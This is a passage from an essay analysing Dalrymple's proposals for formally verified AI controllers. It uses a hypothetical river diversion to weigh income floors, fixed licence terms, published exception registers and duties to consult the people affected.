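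Dalrymple's earlier plan included a similar guarantee. Besides limiting the worst outcomes, he wanted to ensure some good ones, such as everyone having access to enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. Suppose the river's diversion cut a fisher's income from 20,000 to 5,000 a year, while the company's owner earns 500,000. If "previous" means just before the AI starts work, the guarantee protects the owner's full 500,000 but only the fisher's remaining 5,000.

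The floor does less to preserve inequality if the economy grows. If their combined income doubled to 1,010,000, the two floors together would cost 505,000, leaving another 505,000 to share in any way people chose. But growth can't increase the river's ten units. A floor based on need, say 15,000 for everyone, would do more for the person who fishes and cost less, but someone would have to defend the figure. Dalrymple was looking for protection against the worst outcomes, not a theory of justice, and he may have chosen previous income as an example because it is easier to establish and harder to dispute.

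He defended formal limits by comparing them to laws, which he thought had greatly reduced the bad things people do to each other. The comparison is apt, but legislatures can amend laws and courts can interpret them. A default also needs some way to be amended and interpreted.

### Review dates, published exceptions and consultation

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems for fixed terms to make guarantees more reliable. These terms could also give people a regular chance to reconsider the baseline. The review has to include the baseline itself, because repeating the proof will only show again that the same controller meets the same specification.

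The terms that apply if the parties can't agree at the review matter more than how often they meet. If the old terms continue, the company has no reason to accept less than its 9 units. If the terms lapse and the river returns to 5 units in the meantime, the company has to make an offer to the people who fish. American hydropower licenses last 30 to 50 years, and when one expires before a decision on the next, FERC generally issues annual licenses on the existing terms. This keeps the power on, but it also makes delay favor the current operator. An AI controller's license could be much shorter and could specify a fallback that neither side likes much.

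A public register of exceptions, with the reasons and end date for each, would let people see who benefits. If the company received 20 exceptions in a year and nobody else received any, that would be worth investigating. In an emergency, the operator has to open the gates first and publish the exception afterwards. The register has the same weakness as the specification, though, because people who don't know that cold water kills fish won't see a reason for alarm in an entry about water temperature.

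A duty to consult does more to address missing variables, because the people affected may know things that aren't in the model. The controller's own questions about locked features are different, because it chooses them by how much revenue depends on the answers. Dalrymple has also favored a process in which forecasters model what each action would lead to and a wider group of stakeholders decides how good each outcome is for them. That gives the people who fish a say over their own interests, but they can rate only the outcomes that the forecasters include. They should therefore also have a say in what the model covers, before anyone sets the baseline.

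Consultation takes time, and organized groups attend more meetings than scattered ones. It can't reach future residents or people who don't know that the river affects them. A company can also listen and change nothing. Those who fish are in a much stronger position if they can delay the new terms until the river board, or whoever sets the baseline, has answered their objections in writing. A power to delay is weaker than a veto, so it avoids Rae's problem, but it still requires someone other than the controller to explain why the river should have 1 unit and not 5.
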